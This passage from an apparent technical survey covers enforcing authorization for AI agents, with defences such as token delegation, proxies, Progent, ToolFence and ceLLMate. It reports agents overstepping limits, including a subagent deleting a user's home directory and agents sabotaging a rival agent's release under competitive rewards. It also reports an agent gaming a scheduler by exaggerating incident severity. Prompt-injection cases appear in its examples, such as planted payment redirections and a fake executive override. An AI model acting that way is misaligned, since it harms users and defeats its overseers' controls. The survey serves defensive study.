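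The intersection also blocks some legitimate work. Hardy's compiler had to write statistics that its users could not write, and an agent that Dana asks for the company's median salary has to read salaries that she may not see. A small conventional program can read the salaries with its own permissions and return only the median. The developer in Biometric Update does something similar for access requests. The agent can only file a request, and a separate service, whose credentials the agent never sees, makes the change after reading the recorded approval. A scheduled pay run has no user waiting for an answer, so the company has to decide in advance whose permissions limit it.

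### How a request carries two identities

A server can apply the intersection only if it can identify both parties. Under OAuth, a program presents an access token with each request. If the agent forwards Dana's token, the server can't distinguish the agent's requests from hers.

Two extensions to OAuth help. Token exchange lets the agent trade Dana's token for a new one that records her as the person and the agent as the party acting for her. Rich authorization requests let a token name one action on one resource, instead of a broad permission such as "read salaries". A token that uses both might contain:

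```
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": { "sub": "payroll-agent" },
  "aud": "salary-server",
  "authorization_details": [
    { "type": "salary_record",
      "actions": ["read"],
      "identifier": "pay-4471" }
  ]
}
```

Here `sub` is the person, `act` is the agent, and `aud` is the server that should accept the token. As Biometric Update notes, neither standard defines what Dana may delegate, and the receiving system must enforce the limits. A server that reads only `sub` will apply Dana's permissions and ignore the agent's, even though the token identifies both.

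MCP also builds on OAuth. Its current rules, in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026, revision of 28 July), make authorization optional and cover servers that agents reach over HTTP. A tool server running as a local process on the user's machine should instead take its credentials from its environment.

Where the rules apply, the agent's software must name the server it wants a token for, and the server must reject tokens that were not issued for it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) adds that a server calling another service must not pass along the token it received, but must use a separate token from that service's authorization server. Without this rule, a notes server could present Dana's token to the mail service, and the mail service might treat the request as hers.

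Another rule explicitly addresses the confused deputy problem. Some MCP servers act as go-betweens for an outside service and use one fixed ID with it for every client. If Dana has approved that ID before, the outside service may skip its consent page when an attacker's client sends her through the same go-between, and the attacker can gain access she never agreed to. The go-between must therefore get her consent for each newly registered client. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) presents the July revision as a set of lessons from failures like this.

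An agent can accumulate permissions during a long task. If its token lacks a permission partway through, the server replies with the permissions the operation needs. The client should then request a new token that covers those and everything it requested earlier. This keeps the agent from losing permissions it still needs, but it also preserves those it no longer needs. An agent that needed to send one email at nine in the morning may still be able to send mail at five. A company can avoid this by starting each task with a fresh token.

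Tabata (2026) writes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that the revision adds no fundamentally new authorization concepts and mostly clarifies how established OAuth practice applies to agents. That should make the revision easier to adopt for companies that already use OAuth.

### AWS's design for passing on the user's permissions

In August 2026, AWS published a worked design, *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, in which sales and finance staff share one chat agent that answers questions about customers. Sales staff should see contracts and pricing, and finance staff should see invoices and payments.

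When an employee logs in, the login service puts her department into signed tokens. AWS's runtime checks the signature and the department before any of the agent's code runs. The customer records are stored by department in a table in DynamoDB, an AWS database. The agent's own role cannot read that table. It can only present the employee's token to another AWS service, which returns credentials that last 15 minutes and carry her department as a tag. The policy on those credentials allows two read operations, and only on rows whose key matches the tag.

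Suppose a salesperson asks a question and the agent encounters a planted instruction to fetch finance's invoices as well. The agent's credentials carry the tag "Sales", so AWS refuses the query. The agent can't change the tag because it comes from a token that the login service signed. This works like an intersection, though AWS doesn't call it one, because the role limits the actions and the employee's department limits the rows.

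Documents get weaker protection. The agent searches them through a service called Knowledge Bases and adds a filter for the employee's department to each search. AWS warns that only the application enforces this limit, because AWS's permission system cannot check the filter's contents. In AWS's example, ordinary code takes the department from the employee's token, so a model that writes only the search text cannot alter the filter. A bug in that code, or an attacker who controls the agent's program, could still remove the filter and expose every department's documents. For stricter isolation, AWS suggests a separate knowledge base for each department.

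For data in Salesforce, an outside sales system, the design uses token exchange to pass along the employee's identity, and Salesforce applies its own sharing rules to her. But AWS's example sets the actor token to "None" and requests no particular scopes, so Salesforce receives no separate token for the agent and applies those rules only to the employee. The agent is limited by its tool, which runs one fixed query. An attacker who took over the agent's program could try to use the same token for anything else the employee may do in Salesforce.

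AWS describes how the controls should work but reports no attacks against them. The argument for enforcing them in the database is still convincing, because a refusal there doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. The design's main weakness is that permissions apply to whole departments, so two salespeople can see each other's contracts, and the agent can read all of them for either one.

### When agents delegate to agents

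An agent may also work for another agent. Suppose the support agent, which is not allowed to read salaries, asks the payroll agent for one. If the salary server receives only the payroll agent's identity, it returns the salary, even though the pair table's cell for support and salaries is empty.

A handoff should therefore never add permissions. If *P*₀ is the set of actions the original requester may take and *P*ₖ is the set that remains after *k* handoffs, then *P*ₖ₊₁ ⊆ *P*ₖ. The support agent may not read salaries, so no agent later in the chain may read them on its behalf. Without this rule, an attacker who controlled the least trusted agent could ask the most trusted agent for anything that agent can access, and get it.

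*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) enforces narrowing with signed tokens modelled on Hardy's capabilities. The agent declares a purpose for each call. A policy engine then checks, among other things, that the policy permits this purpose and that sensitive arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, don't come only from untrusted text. If every check passes, the engine signs a token for one action on one resource, tied to one agent and one session. In the banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. A separate gateway checks the token before forwarding the call to the tool.

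An agent can pass on part of this authority by signing a child token. Write *a* for the action, *r* for the resource, *b* for the number of calls allowed, *e* for the expiry time and *d* for the number of further handoffs allowed. The child token, with its values marked by primes, is valid only if

*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e* and *d*′ < *d*.

Suppose a supervising agent may read one salary record three times in the next minute and allow two further handoffs. It can let a worker agent read the record once in the next 30 seconds and allow one further handoff. The worker cannot write to the record, read a different one or extend the deadline. When the worker makes its call, the gateway checks every link in the chain back to the token that the policy engine signed, and rejects the chain if any link has been revoked.

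The conditions compare each child only with its parent, so by themselves they would not stop a supervisor with three calls from giving three calls to each of two workers. The conditions also keep the resource fixed, so a supervisor with a token for the whole salary table can't narrow it to one record for a worker.

AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. Because the researchers constructed these attempts themselves, the result mainly shows that the program follows its own rules. They also tested the whole gate on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in what the agent reads. Across 949 attacked cases, the attack success rate fell from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. Each figure comes from a single run, and the tests don't measure delegation separately. With no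 attack, the gate reduced the share of tasks completed by 7.2 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 3.1 points for GPT-4o.

### What gets lost in a handoff

Narrowing permissions protects a user's limit only if the limit reaches the check. If a user says, "prepare the payments, but don't issue any until I approve them", a supervising agent may shorten this to "process the payments" when it briefs a worker. *MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case from July 2026 in which a user asked a coding agent to clean up one project directory, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the incident to an agent with full access to the file system.

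Xu and colleagues built 600 tasks in areas such as finance, healthcare and customer support. Each task included work the agents had to do and actions the user had reserved for approval, and the agents had tools for both. There were no attackers. The researchers compared a single agent, networks of two to eight equal peers, and trees in which one to three levels of supervisors directed two to eight workers. Averaged over five models, the results without any defence were:

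| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Tasks with a reserved action carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Peers | 86.1% | 0.7% |
| Supervisor trees | 97.1% | 11.7% |

Going from one level of supervisors to three raised the share of tasks with a reserved action from 2.7% to 19.8%. Depth may not fully explain the increase, because the deeper trees also had more workers, more handoffs and more exposure to tools. But adding agents doesn't seem to be the cause, since peer networks with as many workers as the deepest trees stayed below 1%. The most likely explanation is that a supervisor rewrites the user's request before a worker sees it. When the user's restriction was lost, it was lost at the first handoff more than 70% of the time.

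A mixed team did worst, with GPT-5.6 Sol supervising GPT-5.4 Nano and reserved actions carried out in 24.9% of tasks. The rate was 9.4% when Nano supervised itself and 1.0%, averaged over the supervisor trees, when Sol supervised copies of itself. According to a language model that judged the transcripts, Sol often left out the restriction when it briefed workers, but it rarely took advantage of the omission when it was the worker, whereas Nano did not show this restraint. Sol's own percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests 200 tasks rather than 600, so small differences in its results mean little, but the gap between 1.0% and 24.9% is too large for this to matter. The result is also a practical concern because using an expensive model to direct cheap ones is an obvious way to save money.

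Xu and colleagues then tried two defences. Both start with a separate model that reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a rule for each tool. The rule allows the tool, requires approval first or forbids it.

- **Checking against the original request.** The rules stay outside the team of agents, and the system checks every call against them. This reduced reserved actions with every model but did not eliminate them. It blocked at most 3.5% of the necessary calls that agents attempted.
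- **Passing the rules down the chain.** Each agent hands the rules to the next and may tighten them but never loosen them. No reserved action went through, but the system blocked up to 54.5% of necessary calls, and the completion rate fell by as much as 36.3 percentage points.

The second result shows that narrowing the rules limits what later agents may do but doesn't ensure that they can still do their work. Supervisors removed too much because they did not know what the workers would need. This counts more against letting agents choose how far to narrow the rules than against signed chains in general. AgentCap leaves less room for this mistake because the action and the resource stay fixed at each handoff, although a supervisor can still allow too few calls or too little time.

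The main experiment automatically approved every confirmation request, so the figures don't show how many of the remaining reserved actions a person would have stopped, or how many requests that person would have tolerated.

### Permissions an agent holds but was not assigned to use

An agent may know its limits and still cross them if its permissions are broader than its job. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) distinguishes the actions a system permits from the smaller set that the agent's assignment covers. For example, a service account may be able to cancel any job in a software project, while the agent using it is responsible for one release. Kanchi counts a violation when an agent changes something through an action that is permitted but outside its assignment. The study covers only actions on another agent's resources, not every use of a permission for the wrong purpose.

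In the main simulation, two agents running the same model each prepared a software release before a shared deadline. One agent started behind and could cancel or restart the other's work, although its written assignment covered only its own release. Kanchi varied three things: whether the reward depended on the agent's own score or on beating the other agent, whether a menu of actions listed interference with the other release, and whether the menu stated what the agent would gain. The competitive reward was 50 + (*S*ᵢ − *S*ⱼ)/2, where *S*ᵢ is the agent's own score and *S*ⱼ the other's. An agent about to lose 0 to 100 could therefore raise its reward from 0 to 50 by ruining the other release.

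The table gives the number of runs, out of 52, in which an agent interfered:

| Reward | Interference on the menu | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own score | Listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own score | Listed with the gain | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | Listed | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Listed with the gain | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The agents had the same permissions in every row, and they always had the tool they needed to interfere. Listing that option in a menu changed their behaviour, especially when the menu also stated the gain. The zeros for GLM-5 are less informative than they look, because it returned no text on 28–35% of calls in two of the conditions without a listing.

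Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never interfered in 100 runs across this simulation and a second one. The reasons they gave were mostly about harm and fairness, and much less often about the limits of their assignment. Opus 5.5 also showed signs of recognising that it was in a test. A company therefore can't safely assume from these results that either model will stay within its assignment when exceeding it seems harmless.

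Kanchi tested defences in the second simulation, in which two agents each had to resolve a security incident and competed for a limited slot. Both could finish on time if they cooperated. With no defence, agents interfered with the other's incident in 3 of 40 runs for GLM-5, 27 for Sonnet 4.5 and 24 for DeepSeek. A simple program that refused any action on an incident not assigned to the caller reduced all three to zero, which was guaranteed because it blocks exactly the actions the study counts as interference. More usefully, the other agent's missed deadlines fell from 15 to 0 for Sonnet 4.5 and from 14 to 0 for DeepSeek. A second defence, in which a smaller model judged each call, also stopped all interference, but one deadline was still missed.

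Kanchi argues that organisations can't set permissions task by task, because assignments change hourly and permissions change slowly. The successful defence suggests they can, at least where assignments are clear. A program that allows only actions in both *P* and *D* is in effect enforcing a permission for each task. It needs an accurate, current record of who has been assigned what, which the simulation supplied but many workplaces don't keep.

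The missed deadline under the second defence happened because one agent exaggerated the severity of its own incident, without interfering with the other agent's. Agents could set the severity of their own incidents, and the system gave the slot to the most severe one, so the other agent lost the slot and finished late. Agents exaggerated severity in a few of the defended runs. Neither defence could have refused the call that changed the severity, because the agent had changed only the incident assigned to it.

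## Where is the check made, and how well does it hold?

An access rule has no effect without an enforcement point. Computer security has had a standard for that component since 1972, when James Anderson set out the idea of a reference monitor in a planning study for the US Air Force. A reference monitor has to meet three requirements:

- It checks every access, and there is no way around it. Saltzer and Schroeder call this complete mediation.
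- The programs it controls cannot tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to verify that it works.

A rule written only in an agent's prompt, such as "never read salaries", meets none of these. Nothing checks the rule when the agent makes a call, so a call that breaks it still goes out. An attacker's text enters the same context as the rule and can contradict it. Whether the agent obeys depends on billions of numbers inside the model, which nobody can verify the way they can a page of code.

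*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* applies complete mediation to agents by checking access at each tool call, instead of relying on a broad credential that the agent received at the start. The check can run in front of the tools, at the data store, in the browser or in the operating system. Its location determines how much information about the requester and the data is available for the decision.

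### Prompt instructions against a proxy

In May 2026, Uppala compared prompt instructions with a proxy, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. When the agent requests a list of tools, the proxy returns only those that the agent's role permits. When the agent calls a tool, the proxy checks the role again, in case the agent has made up a tool name or taken one from injected text.

The test drew on 507 tools from services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack. Uppala wrote 200 tasks that pushed an agent towards a tool outside its role. In one, somebody claiming to be the chief financial officer orders an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000. Each model went through the tasks three times: with all the tools and no guidance, with all the tools and a prompt that listed the permitted ones and forbade the rest, and behind the proxy. The table gives the share of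 tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool:

| Model | No guidance | Rule in the prompt | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The rates without guidance are less alarming than they look, because nobody had told the models which tools were forbidden. The paper's abstract wrongly says these rates came from models that had been told. The rates with a rule in the prompt are the fair measure of how well prompting works, and they vary a lot between models. Claims of authority worked best on Haiku, which chose a forbidden tool in 22% of the tasks containing such claims, even with the rule in its prompt.

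These rates may overstate the problem for newer models, since Qwen and Llama are small models from 2024. The experiment also forced each model to call a tool, so it could not decline. In a follow-up that allowed the models to decline, Uppala gave them 100 requests that their permitted tools could not satisfy. With only a prompt restricting them, Haiku made no call in 99% of cases, Qwen in 35% and Llama in 13%. The two tests used different requests, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but models probably break the rule less often when they are allowed to decline.

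The proxy's results are zeros by design because a model cannot pick a tool that isn't on its list. The proxy refused none of the permitted calls that models attempted on 140 legitimate requests. Compared with the rule in the prompt, the shorter tool list raised Llama's success on those requests from 77.9% to 82.1% but lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%. Haiku stayed below 20% in every condition. The proxy took a median of 1.5 milliseconds to return a tool list on a single machine, while a model typically takes at least half a second to answer.

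The proxy depends on an honest token issuer and tool registry. It also doesn't stop an agent from handing work to another agent with broader permissions.

### Why a list of tools is too coarse

A tool proxy can identify the agent, the tool and the arguments, but Uppala's proxy uses only the agent's role and the tool's attributes. That is not enough for a tool such as `send_money(recipient, amount)`. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $100 to a company, BillPay, and an attacker plants text in a tool's output instructing the agent to pay Mallory instead. A list that permits `send_money` permits both payments, because it lets the model choose the recipient.

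*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) calls this within-tool hijacking and measures how common it is in AgentDojo, the benchmark of office tasks. It compares the tools each user task needs with the tools each attack needs. Of 629 pairs of task and attack, 524 required the attacker to use an extra tool, and 85 used only the tools the task already needed but changed an argument such as the recipient. The other 20 fitted neither description. A perfect list of tools for every task would therefore stop five-sixths of the attacks but miss those 85. Nearly half of the 85 are in the banking tasks, so a tool list would be less effective for an agent that handles money than for the benchmark as a whole.

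The remedy is to write rules about arguments. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this much as Conseca does. A language model writes a policy for the task, and ordinary code checks each call. In Progent, the model also proposes updates to the policy as the agent works.

Their main example starts with a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

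1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The list says to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. An update adds the tools for reading email, finding the user's Slack name and posting a message.
3. The agent finds that the Slack name is "alice". A further update allows messages to that name only.
4. One of the recent emails tells the agent to forward the inbox to an outside address. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call.
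5. The agent posts the summary to "alice", and the task is complete.

The updates are an obvious target, because the model that proposes them reads text from strangers. Progent therefore compares the new policy *P*′ with the old policy *P*. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that *P* allows, Progent applies the update automatically only when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, does this comparison. Any update that would allow a new call needs approval. In the example, the update in step 2 needs approval and the one in step 3 doesn't.

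### How well Progent and ToolFence stop attacks

Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten kinds of agent, it reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed ordinary tasks about as often as they did without Progent on both benchmarks. On ASB, most of the attacks that got through used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Rules the researchers wrote by hand stopped these attacks too.

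The headline results don't test Progent's formal guarantee. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that the update step may loosen a policy when a tool's output contains an attacker's text. Requiring approval for every expansion of a policy should prevent this, but Shi and colleagues approved all expansions automatically in their main tests to simulate a careless user. The 1.0% attack success rate therefore shows how well the policy-writing model behaved without supervision. The rate was slightly lower when they rejected every expansion, and zero when a security-conscious person reviewed the policies. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so reviewing them may be practical.

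The Progent paper also tests three attacks on the policy writer itself, including an automated search for effective injections. These raised the attack success rate only marginally, even with automatic approval. This is encouraging, though most of the experiments used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. With the newer Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. The proportional reduction is similar, but a company that already uses a resistant model has less to gain.

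ToolFence adds a check on where an argument's value came from. Before the agent reads any outside material, a language model turns the user's request into narrow permissions. For the BillPay payment, the permission would be:

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Tool | `send_money` |
| Recipient | BillPay, as stated in the user's request |
| Amount | $100, as stated in the user's request |
| Uses | 1 |

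A payment to Mallory fails the check on the recipient, and a second payment to BillPay fails because the agent has already used the permission. If the user instead asks the agent to pay the bill in a particular file, the recipient must appear in the output of the tool that read that file. The policy can leave arguments that carry no authority, such as the wording of a note, unrestricted.

The first set of permissions may omit a step that the task needs. A separate model then reviews the missing permission and can grant it. Li and colleagues tested the system on four benchmarks. With Qwen3-max as the agent, the results were:

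| Benchmark | Attack | Attack success, without and with ToolFence | Tasks completed when not attacked, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Instructions in data | 21.2%, 0.0% | 66.3%, 64.3% |
| ASB | Instructions in data or saved memory | 40.2%, 4.2% | 71.5%, 67.2% |
| MCPTox | Instructions in tool descriptions | 38.1%, 6.1% | 67.2%, 65.4% |
| AgentLAB | Instructions spread over a long task | 76.3%, 29.4% | 62.4%, 61.1% |

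On 200 AgentDojo cases, ToolFence raised the average time per task from 6.3 seconds to 10.3 seconds. ToolFence adds more delay than Uppala's proxy, mainly because it sometimes waits for a model's judgment.

The argument checks provide most of the security. When Li and colleagues removed them in a test with Llama 3.3 70B on ASB, attack success rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. Removing the model that grants missing permissions barely changed attack success (4.8%), but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, because a policy fixed at the start was too strict for some tasks.

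In another experiment, the researchers gave the checks 285 unauthorised calls and added one restriction at a time. On the AgentDojo banking tasks, a check on the tool alone accepted 89.3% of the calls. Also checking the source of the values lowered this to 84.5%, adding the stage of the task lowered it to 45.2%, and adding a limit on uses lowered it to 6.0%. These reductions are weak evidence of how each restriction would perform against real attacks, because the researchers designed many of the calls to arrive at the wrong stage or exceed the limit. The five banking calls that passed all the restrictions came from a task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as that of a "new landlord". A check on a value's source can't catch this, because the value did come from the user.

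The 29.4% on AgentLAB shows a different weakness. Its attackers spread their instructions over search results, emails, calendar entries and files, so that the harmful step appears to follow from several legitimate ones. Li and colleagues found that the reviewing model could then approve permissions that were too broad. The AgentLAB attackers had refined their instructions against another model, not ToolFence. The AgentDojo attacks used standard templates, so the zero on AgentDojo doesn't show how ToolFence would fare against an attacker who had studied it. Such an attacker would probably target the reviewing model rather than the fixed checks.

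### Checks on the data itself

A proxy that checks only requests has no control over what comes back, such as a ticket with a payslip pasted into it.

A check in the data store can cover individual records and fields. In AWS's design for passing on a user's permissions, for example, the database returned only the rows for the user's department. But the database identifies the requester by the credential sent with the query. If the payroll and support agents share a service account, the database can't tell them apart or apply different rules to them. It also can't control what an agent does with a record after receiving it.

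Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, put a check between the agent and the data store that covers both the request and the response. They work at Redpanda, a company that uses a version of the system in production. Suppose the support agent asks for a list of tickets. The check then works as follows:

1. The surrounding platform supplies the agent's identity, which the agent cannot change.
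2. A component called a connector translates the call into an action on a type of resource, such as listing tickets.
3. The policy allows the call, denies it or holds it for someone to decide.
4. If the policy allows the call, the system can narrow the query, for example to open tickets only.
5. When the results arrive, the system removes forbidden records and fields and masks other protected text. Only then does the agent receive them.

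The data owner sets the maximum access, and a separate policy for each agent can only reduce it. If salaries have their own field, the system can reliably remove that field. It can also try to mask salaries in free text, but Millstone and colleagues describe such masking as best effort, so the pasted payslip could still get through.

The system was tested on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track work and support requests. A trial failed if protected data entered the agent's context, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or the agent completed a forbidden action. Across 3,621 trials with four models, the failure rate in the main comparison fell from 57.6% to 0.2%. With related trials grouped and each group weighted equally, the reduction was 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9).

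The share of requests that the agents fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%. Some of that loss was presumably intended, since an agent can no longer fulfil a request that depends on protected data. Millstone and colleagues therefore also measured useful work completed without a failure or a disclosure. This rose by 21.8 points when one language model judged it and by 19.1 points when another did. Despite this gain, a company would notice the refusals.

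In twenty of the tasks, attackers adapted to the agent's answers. In four trials, the agent reconstructed an exact protected value from other information and included it in its final answer, though the value had never entered its context. In another trial, the number of rows left after filtering revealed a protected fact. The filter had removed the right data each time, so stricter enforcement of the same policy would not have helped.

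### Checks in the browser and on the network

Some agents use websites as a person does, by looking at the page, clicking and typing. Rules about tools work badly for these agents because the tools are general. A click might open an email or delete it, depending on what is under the pointer.

Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) give an example in *ceLLMate* of how easily such rules fail. They blocked a browser agent from going directly to Hacker News, a discussion site, but the agent searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. The rule covered the tool for opening an address but not the other ways to reach the site, so it did not provide complete mediation.

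One solution is to set rules by website. Google's Agent Origin Sets, designed for agents in Chrome, control which origins an agent may access. An origin is roughly a website's address without the path to a page. Meng and colleagues describe the permissions as coarse because an agent gets either read-only or read-write access to an origin. Such rules could keep the support agent off a separate payroll site. But if salaries and tickets are on the same site, the rules cannot give the agent different access to each, and write access to the site covers every change the logged-in user can make.

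The ceLLMate system checks the HTTP requests that the browser sends to a website. An action such as adding a security key to a GitLab account produces a recognisable request, however the agent navigates the page. The website's developers publish an agent sitemap that gives each request a name, such as "view cart" or "place order", and policies refer to those names. A policy can also use values from the page, for example to allow a purchase only if the total is below $50.

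A language model picks the policies that fit the user's request from a prepared list, and the user confirms them. In a test on 209 shopping, travel and programming tasks, three models from 2025 each picked the correct set at least 94% of the time in every category. They were less reliable at filling in details such as a spending limit. On shopping tasks that needed such details, they got both the policies and the details right 81–97% of the time.

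For the security test, Meng and colleagues assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent completely. They wrote twelve scripts that attempted attacks on GitLab, such as deleting a project or stealing an access token, while the active policy allowed only reading and writing issues. The system blocked all twelve. This is strong evidence that the enforcement works, because the result doesn't depend on a model resisting an injection. But the test doesn't measure how often real attacks on an agent succeed, or how many ordinary tasks the agent completes under the policy. It involved only two user tasks, and neither required a forbidden action.

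ceLLMate increased the time for a series of page visits from 13.9 seconds to 14.9 with 100 entries in the sitemap (7%) and to 16.0 with 300 (15%). The system has two significant gaps. It doesn't cover WebSockets, a kind of connection that many sites use for live updates. And if a sitemap is incomplete or wrong, only the browser's existing protections apply, so a missing entry can leave a harmful request unchecked.

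A firewall or other network filter outside the browser would be harder for a compromised browser to get around. But Meng and colleagues point out that such filters usually work at a coarser level and may block other traffic too. For example, a filter that can read only the destination of an encrypted connection can't distinguish viewing a cart from placing an order.

AC4A, Sharma and Grossman's framework, applies the same permissions to application interfaces and web pages. The application describes its data as a tree (in a calendar, years contain months and months contain days) and states which permission each call or part of a page requires. When the agent makes a request, AC4A takes all the permissions the request needs and subtracts those the user has granted. If the agent asks to read the events for 14 to 16 October but has permission only for the 14th and 15th, the 16th remains, so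 AC4A refuses the request.

Each application has to supply the function that does this subtraction. The function must return nothing outside the original need, and it must also keep every part of the need that the permissions don't cover. Sharma and Grossman argue that the first condition is enough to make the check safe, but a function that always returned nothing would meet it, and an agent with permission to read one day could then read the whole calendar. A mistake in this function is as serious as a mistake in the policy, and the people who write the policy may never look at the function's code.

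Sharma and Grossman demonstrate AC4A with a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking that uses Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. These case studies show that the same kind of permission can cover quite different applications. They don't provide an attack success rate to compare with the other systems, and Sharma and Grossman don't present AC4A as a direct defence against prompt injection.

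### Checks in the operating system

An MCP server is an ordinary program, so a proxy can check the calls that go into it but not what it does afterwards. A server that offers a harmless tool for searching tickets could also open the payroll files on the same disk if its process has permission. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Bühler and colleagues found that MCP servers often run with broad access to the machine. They propose AgentBound, which gives servers declared access policies that limit what they can do there.

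SELinux can impose limits of this kind with its existing type enforcement rules. A company could put the ticket server in its own domain and give that domain no rule that allows access to salary files. The kernel would then block the server from opening those files, whether the attempt came from an injected instruction, a bug or malicious code from the server's developer. Tool-level rules don't protect against such malicious code, because the server can behave correctly at its interface and still read the files.

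The operating system has less information about the request itself. It can identify the process, the file and the network address, but not which agent's call led the server to open a file. If the payroll and support agents share a server, that server needs both agents' permissions, so the company should run a separate one for each. The operating system also can't distinguish salaries from tickets in the same database file, or tell whether a message sent through the mail service is going to a customer or an attacker.

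The tool proxy has the opposite limits, which is a good reason to use both. Shi and colleagues note that when Progent runs as a separate proxy, it cannot control tools built into the agent, because those calls never reach it. If one of those tools is a command line, the agent can open files and network connections without a tool-level check, and only the operating system can block them. A policy restricts only the routes on which it is enforced, and in 2026 evaluations, agents reached outside systems when isolation was misconfigured.

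### Forbidden actions and forbidden reads

There is good evidence that a check blocks a single forbidden action at every position the researchers tested. When a policy clearly forbids a call and the call reaches the check, the agent's model has little effect on whether the call is blocked. Meng and colleagues show this most directly, because they tested with scripts instead of a model. The age of the models in the other studies is therefore only a small problem for conclusions about enforcement. It is a bigger problem for conclusions about benefit, because newer agents may follow fewer injected instructions even without a check. It is also a bigger problem for any system in which a model writes the policy or grants exceptions.

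Forbidden reads have been tested less thoroughly. In the AgentDojo experiments, Shi and colleagues allowed non-sensitive read-only tools for every task, so Progent's 1.0% result mostly reflects its control over actions. ToolFence doesn't limit how often an agent may read and lets some local reads through without review. Both choices help the agent gather information, and both benchmarks score a defence mainly on preventing harmful calls. Millstone and colleagues give the clearest measurement of reads, a 0.2% failure rate, but they used simulated services and tested their own company's system. They also left out the production version's controls on writing.

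None of these results covers a permitted action with harmful content. In the GitLab test, the hijacked agent could not create an access token or delete a project, but it could still write issues. ceLLMate doesn't check what a comment says, so the agent could have posted anything it had already read.

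## How can permitted calls add up to a forbidden result?

A salary can leave the company without any agent breaking the pair table. Suppose Omar, the engineer from the earlier example, works at a customer's site and has just had a pay rise:

1. The payroll agent reads Omar's salary record to work out his back pay.
2. It writes a shared note for his manager: "Omar's back pay is settled. New salary $84,000."
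3. The customer files a ticket to ask whether Omar is still assigned to its site. The support agent reads the ticket and searches the shared notes for his name.
4. The support agent emails the customer a reply and pastes in the note.

Every call matches an entry in the table, yet the customer learns Omar's salary because the note includes the figure without the record's label. Nobody attacked the system, but anyone who can file a ticket could deliberately request the same thing.

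### Finding the routes in advance

The company can find this route before it runs either agent. It draws an arrow from a data domain to each agent that may read it, and from each agent to the data domains it may write:

```
salaries --> payroll agent --> shared notes --> support agent --> outbound mail

^
tickets ----------------------------------------------+
```

Data can get from one domain to another if a path of arrows connects them. To compute this, start with the routes that go through a single agent. If *P* is the policy, these are

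*F* = {(*d*, *e*) : some requester domain *r* has (*r*, read, *d*) and (*r*, write, *e*) in *P*}.

Then, whenever *F* contains a route from *d* to *e* and another from *e* to *f*, add the route from *d* to *f*. Repeat until there is nothing left to add. The result is the closure of *F*:

| Data domain | Reaches through one agent | Reaches through any number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries | shared notes | shared notes, outbound mail |
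| Tickets | outbound mail | outbound mail |
| Shared notes | outbound mail | outbound mail |
| Outbound mail | nothing | nothing |

The closure adds only one route, from salaries to outbound mail, which is the one the company wanted to prevent. With twenty data domains, a standard method computes the closure in at most 20³ = 8,000 steps, so the company can repeat the calculation whenever somebody edits the policy.

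Deleting any of the four table entries along the route would close it, but would also stop an agent from doing part of its job. A better fix is to split the shared notes into staff notes, which payroll writes, and customer notes, which support reads. This works until support needs something that payroll wrote, such as confirmation that a refund went through.

Routes from private data to an outbox multiply mainly because agents share stores. Suppose each of ten agents reads a different private data domain and writes to its own outbox. That makes ten routes. If the company adds a notebook that all ten can read and write, the number of routes rises to a hundred, because any agent's data can go through the notebook to any other agent's outbox.

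### Why the graph shows too many routes

The closure assumes that anything an agent reads can turn up in anything it later writes. A payroll agent that only writes "pay run finished" therefore produces the same arrows as one that copies the whole salary table. The graph also ignores time, so it includes a route even if support always reads the notes before payroll writes them. It also marks the route from tickets to outbound mail, even though moving information along that route is the support agent's job.

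Tolerating these false alarms makes a useful guarantee possible. If the closure has no route from salaries to mail, no sequence of permitted calls can copy a salary into an email, whatever the model does. But this holds only if the table covers every place where agents can leave data, including logs and caches, which are easy to overlook as storage.

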